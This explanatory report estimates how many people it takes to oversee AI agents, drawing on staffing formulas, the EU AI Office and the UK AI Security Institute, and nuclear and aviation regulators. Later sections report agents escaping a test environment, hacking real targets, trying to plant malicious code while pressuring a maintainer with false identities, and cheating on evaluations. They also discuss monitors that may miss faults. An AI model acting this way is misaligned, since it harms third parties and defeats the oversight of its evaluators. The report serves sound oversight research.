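# Human oversight capacity: how many people it takes to monitor powerful AI and judge its risks

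## What oversight capacity is and how to calculate it

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means people watch an AI system while it is in use, judge what it does and step in when it goes wrong. Airlines, hospitals and factories have long relied on people to supervise automatic equipment. AI is harder to supervise because the systems now act in large numbers and faster than a person can read, and few people are trained to check them.

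The most demanding cases involve frontier models, which are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the agents that companies build on them. An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps, using tools such as a browser, a code editor or a payment account. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, distinguishes agents from ordinary software: "a process executes a program; an agent pursues a goal". A reviewer can read the rules a developer has written for an ordinary program before it runs, but an agent works out its actions as it goes, from its goal, observations and memory, so there is no finished plan to read beforehand. According to Foster, this changes the supervisor's job from issuing commands to deciding where to direct attention.

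Oversight capacity is the amount of AI activity that a group of people can check well enough to notice a serious fault and act on it in time. A team that reads every log, but finds the fraudulent payment a week after the money has gone, has very little of it. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, write a broader version of the idea as an equation:

G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t)

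Here C_AI stands for the consequential capabilities of AI systems at time t, and C_control stands for the combined capacity of developers, governments, institutions and technical systems to understand, evaluate, monitor, constrain and interrupt those systems. The difference G widens whenever capabilities grow faster than control. Neither quantity has an agreed scale, and a widening gap does not prove that control has failed, because the safeguards may have been stronger than needed. Reviewers' time is one part of control that can be measured in hours, so at least this part can be calculated.

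### The tasks of an overseer

An overseer has to observe what the system does, understand it, judge whether it is acceptable and intervene if it is not. Observing requires usable evidence. Someone with two minutes can hardly use a 40,000-line log, while a summary written by the system is easy to use but makes the overseer dependent on the system's own account. Understanding requires time. Judging requires the authority to say no to a manager with a deadline, because without it the overseer can only observe. Intervening requires a way to stop the system before the harm is done.

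Johann Laux, who studies human oversight at the Oxford Internet Institute, gives the example of an AI system that looks for cancer in lung scans while a trained radiologist or oncologist checks its recommendation. This example meets all the conditions, because the doctor has the image, some time, and the professional standing to disagree, and can stop the system by ignoring it. Agents are harder to oversee. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, point out that an emergency switch works only if someone can specify in advance which events should trigger it, which is often impossible for an agent in a new situation. Rolling the system back requires a safe earlier state, which may no longer exist once an agent has sent money or published a file.

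An overseer who has the responsibility but not the means to act becomes what the researcher Madeleine Elish named a "moral crumple zone", a person who absorbs the blame and shields the technology. Laux cites two Boeing crashes for which people first blamed the pilots, and only later understood that an automated system had kept pushing the nose of the aircraft down. He adds that people tend to trust an AI system more when they hear that a human is in the loop, but this trust is misplaced if the human is ineffective.

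Automation bias and approval fatigue make even a well-placed overseer less effective. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's output without checking it, because the system is usually right. Approval fatigue is the decline in a reviewer's attention after many requests for approval. They have different causes, so either can occur without the other. A doctor who sees three recommendations a day may have automation bias without fatigue. A reviewer who entirely distrusts the system can still be tired by the four-hundredth request.

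### Levels of technical literacy

A person with technical literacy can judge evidence about an AI system without relying on its maker, because they know enough about how the system works, how people test it and how it fails. Three levels of technical literacy are worth separating because they belong to different professions.

The most common oversight skill is the ability to judge an output in one's own field. A radiologist can judge an AI's reading of a scan, and a tax lawyer can judge a draft tax opinion, without knowing anything about neural networks. But they cannot tell from single outputs how often the system makes mistakes on cases they never see, or whether it behaves differently elsewhere.

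Answering those questions takes someone who can run tests on a model and interpret the results. This person chooses the tasks, checks whether the answers were in the model's training data, and knows how much a score would change if the test were repeated or the model had better tools. They can use the same skills to set up an automated monitor and find out what it misses.

Researchers who study the model itself examine how training shaped it and which internal computations produce its behaviour. They usually need access to the model's weights, the learned numbers that commercial developers tend to keep private.

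These levels involve different skills. Someone who can trace a computation through a neural network may be unable to read a lung scan, so an organisation short of radiologists can't fill the gap by hiring model researchers. A job title doesn't prove that someone has the right skill either. Laux describes an employer who gives a new overseer two sheets of paper about bias and errors and counts that as instruction. He argues that the employer would have to test the overseer afterwards to know whether the instructions work. He would like researchers to evaluate every oversight policy this way, but accepts that the cost and delay may not suit businesses.

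### Approving, watching and inspecting

How much a given number of people can oversee depends on whether the agent must wait for their approval. In the closest arrangement, which specialists call having a human "in the loop", a person approves each action before the agent takes it. Every action is reviewed, but the agent can go no faster than its reviewer. A person "on the loop" watches while the agent works and interrupts when something looks wrong. This saves a great deal of time, but an action may take effect before a human has seen it.

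As programmers gain experience, they seem to move from approving an AI agent's actions to watching it work. *Anthropic Measures AI Agent Autonomy in Real-World Use* (2026), a short summary of the AI company's study of its own coding agent, Claude Code, reports that experienced users grant the agent more autonomy and also monitor it actively. The median stretch of unattended work is about 45 seconds, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. The very longest stretches grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, and someone has to set aside working time to watch a stretch that long.

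Inspecting the developer is different from reviewing single actions. In November 2026 the Berkeley nonprofit METR published an analysis based on Anthropic's internal data and staff interviews. Its main finding, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), was that the company was developing AI about twice as quickly as a year before. Someone reviewing single actions could not have seen that. But an inspector sees things only after they happen and depends on what the company will show and let the inspector publish. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, acknowledged that the company had redacted a lot and that this made METR's work harder for others to check.

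### The staffing formula

Where people review individual actions, their number follows from a short multiplication:

reviewers needed at any moment = agents × actions per agent per hour × escalation rate × minutes per review ÷ 60

The escalation rate is the share of an AI system's actions that reaches a person for review, usually after an automated monitor has sorted them. Multiplying the number of agents by the actions each takes per hour and by the escalation rate gives the number of reviews that arrive each hour. Multiplying that by the minutes each review takes gives the minutes of work that arrive each hour, and dividing by 60 gives the number of people needed.

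Anthropic's operations give a realistic scale for the calculation. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the company reported in September 2026 that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on its most-used internal platform at any one time in August. This example assumes that each agent takes 20 actions an hour, that a person reviews 1% of actions and that each review takes 2 minutes; these three values are not Anthropic's figures. The agents then take 600,000 actions an hour, of which 6,000 need review. Those reviews take 12,000 minutes, or 200 hours, so 200 people must be reviewing at any moment.

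Agents run around the clock, so keeping 200 reviewer posts filled takes 33,600 hours of work a week (200 posts × 168 hours). If an employee has 30 productive hours a week after leave, training and breaks, the operation needs 1,120 full-time equivalents (one full-time equivalent, or FTE, is the work of one person employed full time). Each reviewer on duty is responsible for 150 agents. That is far above any plausible fan-out, which is the number of agents one person can supervise at once without neglecting any. It is possible here only because people review just 1% of actions.

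| Change to the example | Reviewers at any moment | Employees (FTE) |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 200 | 1,120 |
| 60,000 agents | 400 | 2,240 |
| 45 actions an hour | 450 | 2,520 |
| Every action escalated | 20,000 | 112,000 |
| 0.1% of actions escalated | 20 | 112 |
| 10 minutes per review | 1,000 | 5,600 |
| 30 seconds per review | 50 | 280 |
| 20 productive hours a week | 200 | 1,680 |
| 40 productive hours a week | 200 | 840 |

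Because the terms are multiplied together, errors in estimating them compound. Doubling the assumed actions, escalation rate and review time raises the required staff eightfold, to 8,960, while halving all three lowers it to 140. The figure of 45 actions an hour has some basis. Mint reports that Anthropic's monitors analysed more than a billion agent decisions in August, or about 45 per agent per hour if all of them came from those 30,000 agents and a decision is the same as an action.

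The escalation rate has by far the widest range, and Anthropic's is very different from the one in the example. Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026) reports that the company measures its monitoring by coverage, latency and escalation rate. Coverage is complete, at least on that platform. Software screens every action before the agent carries it out, as Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* also reports. The software blocked about one decision in 47,000. A separate monitor checks records afterwards and flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for more automated review. About 50 cases a week reach a human.

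At an hour per case, 50 cases are work for fewer than two employees. Even at ten hours each they would occupy only about 17. Almost the whole distance between that and 1,120 comes from trusting software to decide what people see. Whether the trust is deserved is not something these figures can settle, since a low number of blocks and escalations fits both well-behaved agents and a monitor that misses things, and the published counts do not include the harmful actions that got through. (Monitors also raise false alarms, which use up reviewers' time without finding a fault.)

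The formula can also be used in reverse, to calculate how many actions a given staff can review. An organisation that can afford 168 employees, enough to keep 30 reviewers on duty, can handle 900 two-minute reviews an hour, which is 0.15% of the 600,000 actions in the example. A manager with a fixed budget may well set the monitor to escalate only 0.15% of actions, whatever the danger. If the monitor escalates more than the reviewers can handle, the queue grows. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that human code review has already become the bottleneck at Anthropic, as expected when machines write more code and people read it no faster than before.

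Two hundred reviewers is also just enough for the average load, with nobody ever idle. Escalations come in bursts, so a team staffed for the average falls behind during the first one. Keeping reviewers busy 80% of the time would take 250 posts and 1,400 employees to fill them. Delay matters because an agent that takes 20 actions an hour acts every three minutes. If a two-minute review first waits two minutes in a queue, it ends after the agent's next action, unless the agent has to pause.

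The formula's main limitation is that it counts reviews without measuring their quality. In the table, cutting the review from two minutes to 30 seconds reduces the staff needed by 840, but the calculation doesn't account for any loss of quality. A rough correction is to estimate what share of serious faults the monitor escalates, what share of those the reviewer recognises, and how often the action is then stopped in time. With invented but not pessimistic values of 90%, 70% and 80%, the system catches about half of serious faults. Recognition might be the weak term because reviewers see serious faults so rarely. A reviewer who spends two minutes on each action completes 180 reviews in six productive hours. If one escalated action in 1,000 is a serious fault, the reviewer meets one roughly every five or six working days, after about a thousand correct approvals, which strongly encourages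 automation bias and approval fatigue.

### Articles 14 and 26 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, requires human oversight of AI systems it classes as high-risk. These include systems used as safety components in certain regulated products, as well as systems for listed uses such as education, employment, law enforcement and the administration of justice. The Act divides responsibility for oversight between the provider, who develops the system, and the deployer, who uses it.

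Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, monitor its operation, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and halt the system in a safe state, for instance with a stop button. Under the article, they should also remain aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, to monitor the system according to the provider's instructions, and to suspend its use when certain risks arise.

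Gardhouse and colleagues find a gap between Articles 14 and 26. Providers have to build in oversight measures or specify them for the deployer, but on their reading Article 26 requires only passive observation and suspension from deployers, and the general duty to follow instructions does not clearly oblige deployers to set up anything complex. They also doubt that Article 14 suits agents, since it assumes that a person can understand the system's behaviour in real time and can feasibly stop or reverse it. Many agents may fall outside both articles, because most count as AI systems under the Act but not necessarily as high-risk ones.

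Neither article sets a number of overseers, a ratio of people to systems or a minimum time per review. Article 14(5) comes closest, requiring, with some exceptions, that at least two competent people separately confirm a match from remote biometric identification before the deployer acts on it. But it doesn't set how many such people a deployer must employ. A company that put one trained person in charge of a thousand high-risk systems would break no numerical limit, and a regulator would have to base a case on words like "effectively".

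The high-risk duties are not yet enforceable, because the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems in the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for those in regulated products. Laux attributes the delay to missing technical standards, which would turn the requirement for human oversight into a procedure. The International Organization for Standardization is writing a standard on human oversight, but it was not near completion when Laux spoke.

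## Government teams in Brussels and London

The EU has delayed its duties for high-risk AI systems, but not its rules for general-purpose AI models, the versatile models on which companies build chatbots and agents. The AI Office, part of the European Commission in Brussels, enforces these rules, while national authorities supervise most other AI systems. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has had the power to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models, restrict their availability and impose fines. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) in London has more technical staff than the AI Office and tests leading models before their release, but it has no legal power over their developers.

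### The AI Office's powers and workload

Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, explains how the AI Office can increase the pressure on a developer. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, it can start by demanding technical documentation, summaries of training data and reports on the model. If the answers are inadequate, or if the Office's scientific panel warns of a systemic risk (a large-scale danger such as a cyberattack, a biological weapon or loss of control over a model), Article 92 allows it to evaluate the model, appoint independent experts to help and demand access to the source code. Article 93 allows it to order the developer to reduce a risk or, in extreme cases, to withdraw the model from the European market. Before it evaluates a model or gives an order, the Office can open a formal dialogue with the developer, and the Commission can make any resulting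 promises about systemic risk legally binding.

According to tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*, a developer that withholds information, refuses access or disobeys an order risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Christoph puts the maximum for Alphabet, Google's parent company, at more than €9 billion. A company facing a fine that large has a strong reason to contest the technical findings behind it, so the Office needs people who can defend them.

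The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August, as Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports. Some concerned model security, independent evaluations and monitoring after release. The Commission hasn't named the recipients, though they reportedly include developers of some of the most advanced models. Other requests went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. Reading the replies takes longer than sending the requests, and only officials who can tell a thorough safety test from a superficial one can judge the replies about safety.

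Besides the models themselves, the Office supervises AI systems that come from the same company as the underlying model, and AI built into very large online platforms and search engines. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reports that the Office has also opened separate channels for complaints from citizens and businesses, for whistleblowers at AI companies, and for firms worried about a model their own product depends on. Staff have to sort these submissions and follow up on them.

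More staff would not solve every problem, because it is sometimes unclear whether the law applies. In July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped a restricted test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a New York Times report that it was unclear whether the Act could be enforced in this case, because it generally exempts testing before a model's release.

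### Reconciling the staff counts

Published figures for the AI Office's staff range from about 35 to 145, mainly because they refer to different parts of it. One of its six units, the AI safety unit (A3), supervises the most advanced models. At the end of July 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the unit had 36 people, while tportal reported 37. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, had earlier told the European Parliament that the unit had over 40, according to *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* (Pisonero Hernández). At the end of September, the New York Times counted about 40, according to Uuk.

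None of these sources explains the difference. A few people may have left before July and a few joined afterwards, or the sources may have counted temporary staff differently. Whether the unit has 36 people or 41 makes little practical difference.

Politis reports that the safety unit and the unit for AI regulation and compliance have 71 people combined, which leaves 34 or 35 for compliance. Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis* cites a Commission official who put the whole Office's staff at about 145 in early August. On these figures, about half the staff work in the two units most concerned with enforcing the Act, and about a quarter work on the safety of the most advanced models. The other units have tasks such as international coordination and promoting socially useful AI.

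Reports differ on how many people are being added and when. Politis reports that the Commission expects about 40 more positions to open in the two units during 2027. ABC News' *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026), an Associated Press report from 31 July, describes 38 additional people as part of an expansion already under way. These may well be the same posts, in which case the new staff will arrive later than the Associated Press report suggests. If the Commission fills 40 posts and nobody leaves, the two units will have 111 people.

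The Office's earlier hiring plans are a reason for caution about that. In autumn 2025 it had more than 125 staff and planned to recruit another 35 by the end of the year, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. In November 2025 MLex's *EU’s AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* reported a plan for 53 more. By August 2026 the Office had grown by only about 20 people.

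### How many staff the AI Office needs

Several people and organisations have proposed larger numbers, and it is easy to confuse them because they cover different parts of the work.

| Part of the work | Staff in mid-2026 | Proposed staff | Proposed by |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety unit | 36 to about 40 | 100 | Bengio and Schaake |
| Safety and compliance units | 71 | Over 200 by the end of 2025 | Axel Voss |
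| Supervision of general-purpose models | Between 36 and 71, depending on who counts | At least 160 by 2030 | Pour Demain |
| Implementation of the Act | At least 71 | 200 | Bengio and Schaake |
| Whole AI Office | About 145 | No figure | – |

In December 2024, Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament who helped to negotiate the AI Act, argued for more staff to implement it in *Getting serious about AI rules* (Voss, 2024). He compared the roughly 30 people then implementing the Act with the more than 150 at the UK institute, which had no law to enforce. He pointed out that Virkkunen had promised 200 staff for the team enforcing the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, and asked for the same ambition for AI. He added that the Office needs expertise in every systemic risk, as well as in the market and in law.

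Voss's figure comes from other regulators and his own judgement. He doesn't list the tasks or estimate how long each one takes. The comparison with the Digital Services Act is rather weak, because the figure of 200 was a political promise and nobody had shown that it was enough to supervise platforms. The British comparison is better because the institute studies the same models. If anything, it suggests Brussels needs more people than London, because an enforcement office needs lawyers as well as testers. Voss still thinks enforcement is too weak, and Uuk reports that he recently called it "not on the level" he would like.

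The think tank Pour Demain called for 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. Christoph reports its conclusion that the Office's projected staff and budget look inadequate for its enforcement work, but gives no calculation. AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026), a short Czech news item, says that eight think tanks and dozens of experts asked for the same number in an open letter. Their support adds political weight to the number but doesn't make it more accurate. The whole Office coincidentally hoped to reach roughly 160 staff in 2025. Someone who confused the two figures could think that the Office, with 145 people, had almost met Pour Demain's target, which covers only staff supervising general-purpose models.

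Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, have reportedly called for 100 people in the safety unit and 200 to implement the Act. Both helped lead work on the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, so they know the duties well, but the reports of their proposal don't explain how they reached these totals. Dagens PS writes that the work will probably require more than 150 people, also without explaining the figure. All these proposals are a few times larger than the present staff, which could mean that informed people independently see the same shortage or that they have read each other's estimates.

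A rough calculation shows how many people it could take to check new models. Suppose, for illustration, that 12 developers each release four major models a year and that checking one release takes five people six weeks. (These are not the Office's figures.) The 48 releases would then take 1,440 person-weeks, or about 33 full-time employees if each works 44 weeks a year. That is nearly the whole safety unit, which would leave almost nobody to follow up incidents, answer whistleblowers or prepare a legal case.

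The Office would need 160 people for the same checks if it faced twice as many releases and spent two and a half times as much work on each. Neither assumption is absurd. Under the original assumptions, about eight people would be enough if it checked only one release in four. The share of releases it checks affects staffing in the same way as the escalation rate in the staffing formula, and no law sets that share. AI Founders expects 36 officials to act selectively, mostly in response to complaints. A staffing target makes little sense until the Commission says what share of models it means to examine and how closely.

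### Pay, nationality and vacancies

The Office would find it hard to hire 100 more specialists even with the money in hand. In autumn 2025, Transformer reported, its job advertisements offered between $55,000 and $120,000 a year, with little tax to pay. This is good pay in most sectors, but technical staff at the top AI companies can easily earn seven figures. The Commission's pay scales leave it little room to make a better offer. Hiring also takes several months, and Risto Uuk, who works on EU policy at the Future of Life Institute and writes the newsletter cited above, told Transformer that some applicants take other jobs while they wait. (His institute campaigns to reduce the risks of powerful technologies, and wants a bigger AI Office.)

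Nationality further limits whom the Commission can hire. Its staff must be EU citizens, and there is political pressure to recruit from all 27 countries. András Baneth, a consultant on EU staffing, told Transformer that he doubts there is any written rule about this balance. Siddhi Pal of the think tank Interface said that the pool of European specialists is very small, and that many of them move to the United States or prefer cities such as London and Paris to Brussels.

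The senior posts also took a long time to fill. According to tportal, the safety unit had no permanent head from mid-2024 until the end of 2025, and the director of the AI Office, Lucilla Sioli, ran it in the meantime. In January 2026 the Commission appointed Matthieu Delescluse, an experienced official with a doctorate in neuroscience but no direct background in AI safety. Applications for chief scientific adviser closed in December 2024. Politis reported the appointment of Alessandro Abate, an Oxford professor, around the end of July 2026, about 19 months later.

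The cost of more staff looks small by comparison. In February 2026 nine EU governments wrote a letter opposing a Commission plan for about 2,500 additional posts between 2028 and 2034, which Lidovky.cz's *Evropská komise by si měla utáhnout opasek* puts at €1.4 billion. That is about €80,000 per post per year, so 100 more people for the AI Office would cost roughly €8 million a year. The true figure is probably higher, because the Commission would fill the posts gradually and specialists are paid at the upper end of the scale. The letter covered the Commission as a whole, but a freeze on new posts from 2028 would make it harder for the Office to reach Pour Demain's target by 2030.

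The Commission has partly answered the criticism. Piotr Müller, a Polish member of the European Parliament, asked whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce rules for advanced models. Virkkunen replied with the staff numbers and added that most people in the safety unit have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity, as Pisonero Hernández reports. The EU's cybersecurity agency also provides support. Parliament still cannot tell from this how many models the unit can examine in a year, which it would need to know to judge the Office's capacity.

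The Commission can also call on a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, who advise the AI Office and, on request, national authorities, according to the European Parliament's *Enforcement of the AI Act* (2026). They are outside advisers, so they should not be counted as full-time employees. The Office could also pay private evaluators to test models, but it would still need its own staff to choose them and check their work.

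### The AI Security Institute

AISI, which is mainly a research organisation within the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, has avoided several of these obstacles. The government set it up to work like a start-up, can pay its specialists more than ordinary civil servants earn, and accepts nearly all nationalities for many technical roles. AISI had just over 30 researchers in May 2024. Transformer reports that by August 2025 it employed around 250 people, about 90 of them technical. AISI itself lists more than 100 technical staff, £66 million in funding per financial year and priority access to public computing resources worth over £1.5 billion. At least two people from the EU's AI Office moved to AISI in 2025.

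The major developers give the institute access to their advanced models under voluntary agreements, according to Country News' *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents implicated in new breaches*. If a company refused access, the institute could not fine it, and if a test went badly, it could not stop the release. There is little sign so far that this dependence makes the institute reluctant to publish embarrassing findings. In July 2026 AISI published a post reporting that models cheated in all of its evaluations of their hacking abilities, and another on its attempts to defeat the monitors that AI companies use internally. Attempts like these can show whether a monitor that escalates very little, such as Anthropic's, is missing serious faults.

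### The test runs of July 2026

A routine test in July 2026 showed how much such a team can find and what it can overlook. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge on seven models in a simulated computer network. The agents had access to the open internet, and the institute had switched off the developers' filters against hacking to measure the models' full abilities. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations.

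Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of the unsanctioned actions, and the other two came from a single run with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Such actions occurred in about 21% of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 and 3% of the 35 runs with GPT-5.6 Sol. There were none in the 44 runs with the other five models.

These percentages are weak evidence of how the models behave in ordinary use. One agent was responsible for most of the actions, and later agents found and used material that an earlier agent had left online, so the runs were not independent. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that it could not solve the challenge within the rules. This mistake doesn't fully explain the rule-breaking, because agents also broke the rules in some runs with correct instructions. The institute can't yet say how far the agents understood that they were dealing with real people.

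In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and used false identities to pressure the project's maintainer, who refused the code. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but it acknowledged that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, through human vigilance rather than a technical barrier. It informed the people affected and worked with GitHub, which hosted the project, to remove what the agent had left there.

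The unsanctioned actions began on 25 July, and AISI noticed them on the morning of 28 July, when its general security monitoring detected unusual data leaving a test system. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and stopped every run within an hour of the alert. By the definition used here, the institute's oversight capacity for these runs was low until the alert, because it had no monitoring built to watch them as they happened. Capacity was high afterwards, with the same employees. Hiring more researchers would have raised it before the alert only if some of them had been watching the runs.

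Over the following hours and days, the institute investigated the incident by combining automated scans of the records with manual analysis by experts. It then promised tighter controls on internet access, live monitoring and checks that each task can be solved as intended. On 1 October, AISI published an update on these security changes that also listed the work still to be done, and on 23 October it published an investigation into why Mythos 5 had behaved as it did. It has also released a tool that helps evaluators read the records of long agent runs. AISI tested GPT-6 Astra in simulations and reported on 28 September that the model attempted similar unsanctioned attacks more often than OpenAI's earlier models.

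The AI Office probably could not run a test programme like this with about 40 people who also have to enforce a law. But it could demand Anthropic's documents about Mythos 5, which AISI can only request. Sharing results would let each team benefit from the other's strengths and save governments from repeating the same tests. The EU and the UK belong to an international network that is developing common evaluation methods. The EU has backed a proposal by Finland and Norway, with 20 other signatories, for an international body to monitor AI safety, which would also need specialists.

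### The worldwide supply of specialists

In 2025 Stephen McAleese, who has tracked the growth of AI safety as a field, estimated that about 1,100 full-time equivalents worked on it worldwide, around 600 of them in technical research. He listed the organisations known to work on AI safety, estimated the relevant staff at each and added up the results. The main objection is that his total is too low, because it probably leaves out university researchers and company engineers who do similar work under another name. Outsiders can also only guess at the size of the safety teams inside large AI companies. The field has probably grown since then.

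Even if the true number is twice as high, governments are competing for a small group. AISI's technical staff of about 100 is equal to a sixth of McAleese's technical total. Expanding the EU's safety unit from 40 to 100 people would take the equivalent of another tenth if all the recruits came from that group. Brussels can only hire the EU citizens in it. Most people in the group already have jobs, many of them at companies that the governments want to check.

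People from outside AI safety research can also do oversight work. The Commission has recruited people from cybersecurity, and a good software engineer could learn to review many of an agent's actions. Recruiting from other fields matters because oversight can require so many people. In the earlier staffing example, reviewing 1% of the actions of 30,000 agents at a single company took 1,120 full-time employees, slightly more than McAleese's estimate of the number of people in the entire AI safety field.

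## Inspectors of reactors and aircraft, and auditors of AI companies

Nuclear and aviation regulators also have far fewer experts than the companies they check, and two American agencies have dealt with this in opposite ways. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) stations its own employees at every nuclear power plant. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which must approve each new aircraft design, lets manufacturers' employees do most of the checking on its behalf. The outside evaluators who began working inside Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026 are like the NRC's inspectors in that they work on site but aren't employed by the company they inspect. However, that company chooses them, as in the FAA's system.

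### Resident inspectors at nuclear plants

The NRC says it has about 150 on-site employees, called resident inspectors, including at least two at each plant and some at fuel factories and construction sites. They visit the control room, read the operators' logbook, watch tests and repairs, and ask plant employees about safety concerns. If they find a serious problem, they tell the operator and their own managers, and the NRC can take enforcement action.

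Reactor inspectors used to travel to plants from regional offices. They spent only about a quarter of their time on site, according to *Is It Working*, an early review of the resident programme. In a trial that began in 1974, two inspectors lived close enough to cover four sites between them. The NRC adopted resident inspection after a 1977 study, starting with 20 sites.

Two resident inspectors provide roughly 3,100 hours of work a year at a plant, if each works the 30 productive hours a week assumed in the staffing formula. Some of that time goes to preparation and reports. Specialists from the regional offices add 10 to 25 routine inspections a year, on subjects such as fire protection and radiation, according to the NRC's *Reactor Inspection Basics*.

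Resident inspectors still see only a sample of what happens at a plant. The NRC asks them in its guidance to spend at least 50 hours a year at each site late at night, at weekends or on holidays. Nights and weekends alone make up about 4,300 hours, so an inspector has to be there for little more than 1% of them. Operators don't know when an inspector will be there, which gives them a reason to follow the rules the rest of the time.

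The NRC also tries to stop its inspectors from growing too close to the people they inspect. A resident inspector can stay at one plant for no more than seven years, must disclose any earlier relationship with its staff, and is discouraged from attending social events with them. Plant operators fund most of the NRC's budget through fees, but the NRC hires the inspectors, pays their salaries and decides where they work.

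When inspectors rotate to another site, they take their knowledge of the plant with them. In November 1997, resident inspectors had spent an average of only 1.36 years at their current site, and senior residents 2.13 years (NRC 1997). The average for residents had fallen by 24% since 1994, partly because unusually many had left. These figures are old, but they suggest that a regulator may find it harder to keep inspectors at a site long enough than to rotate them on time.

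### Boeing's employees as the FAA's delegates

The FAA has delegated some of its work for more than 50 years. Under the older system, it appointed individual engineers, some of them employed by manufacturers, and each had a contact at the agency. In 2005 it created a programme that lets approved companies appoint the delegates themselves. These delegates make decisions for the FAA while the company pays and supervises them.

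The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) is the most detailed account of how this worked at Boeing. It cites two staff counts for the FAA office that oversaw Boeing's roughly 1,500 delegates. An international review team reported 45 employees in October 2019, of whom 24 were engineers and only six were senior engineers. The Transportation Department's inspector general counted 42 in June 2020, including 23 engineers. *Watchdog highlights ‘weaknesses’ in FAA oversight, urges further reform* (Gates, 2021) gives the inspector general's later count of 47, including 25 engineers and technical project managers.

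The often-quoted figure of about 45 officials is therefore accurate, though all three counts date from after the aircraft's certification in March 2017. It also overstates the office's strength, because only about half of these people were engineers. If 24 engineers each spent 30 productive hours a week only on supervision, they could give each delegate about 25 hours a year, but they also had certification work of their own.

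The FAA delegated 28 of 87 certification tasks for the 737 MAX to Boeing in 2013, and by November 2016 Boeing had 79 of 91. A share that large was not unusual, since four American manufacturers approved about 94% of the certification activities for their own aircraft in 2018. But delegation was meant for low-risk and well-understood designs, so that the FAA could concentrate on new or safety-critical ones. On the 737 MAX, the FAA initially kept safety documents about new flight-control software but later delegated them to Boeing.

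### What the FAA did not learn about the 737 MAX

The software, called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), lowered the planes' noses in the two Boeing crashes that Laux cites. The crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed a total of 346 people.

Boeing had played down the software's novelty from early on. In 2013 its staff worried that presenting MCAS as a new function could lead to more certification work and pilot training. According to the House committee, a Boeing delegate approved a plan to describe it to outsiders as an addition to an existing system. Boeing's lawyers later pointed out that the staff had agreed to keep the name MCAS, but the committee replied that, according to the same record, the staff would use the name only internally.

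In March 2016 Boeing redesigned MCAS, greatly increasing its power to lower the plane's nose, but did not send the FAA the certification documents about the change, according to AIN's *IG Report Says Boeing Withheld Max Data from FAA* (2020). Some FAA employees knew about the change because they took part in the test flights. But the certification engineers and the officials who approved pilot training told the inspector general that they were unaware of it, Courthouse News reports. The training officials did not know that MCAS had become more powerful when they allowed Boeing to remove it from the pilots' manual.

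Several of Boeing's delegates also knew about a flight simulator session in which one of the company's test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and judged the result "catastrophic". In 2016 one delegate asked whether pilots could cope if MCAS activated repeatedly, and another asked about the effect of faulty sensor data. Colleagues at Boeing explained these concerns away, and nobody passed them to the FAA because no rule required it.

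The House committee concludes that FAA specialists would probably have recognised the danger if they had known the details. Democratic staff wrote its report, and the committee's Republicans called it partisan, according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. But the Department of Transportation's inspector general, who works for neither party, also found in 2021 that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash, even though Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process.

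More FAA engineers might have asked better questions, but a lack of staff was only part of the problem. The flight-test staff could have told their colleagues about the redesign without the FAA hiring anyone. Delegates also communicated with the FAA's experts through Boeing's managers, an arrangement partly intended to limit the number of enquiries the experts received. In Boeing's 2016 survey of delegates, 39% of respondents perceived potential "undue pressure", and 29% feared consequences if they reported it. *FAA again under fire over MAX certification process* (Dowling, 2021) quotes the inspector general's findings that some engineers worked on a design and then approved it for the FAA.

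### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

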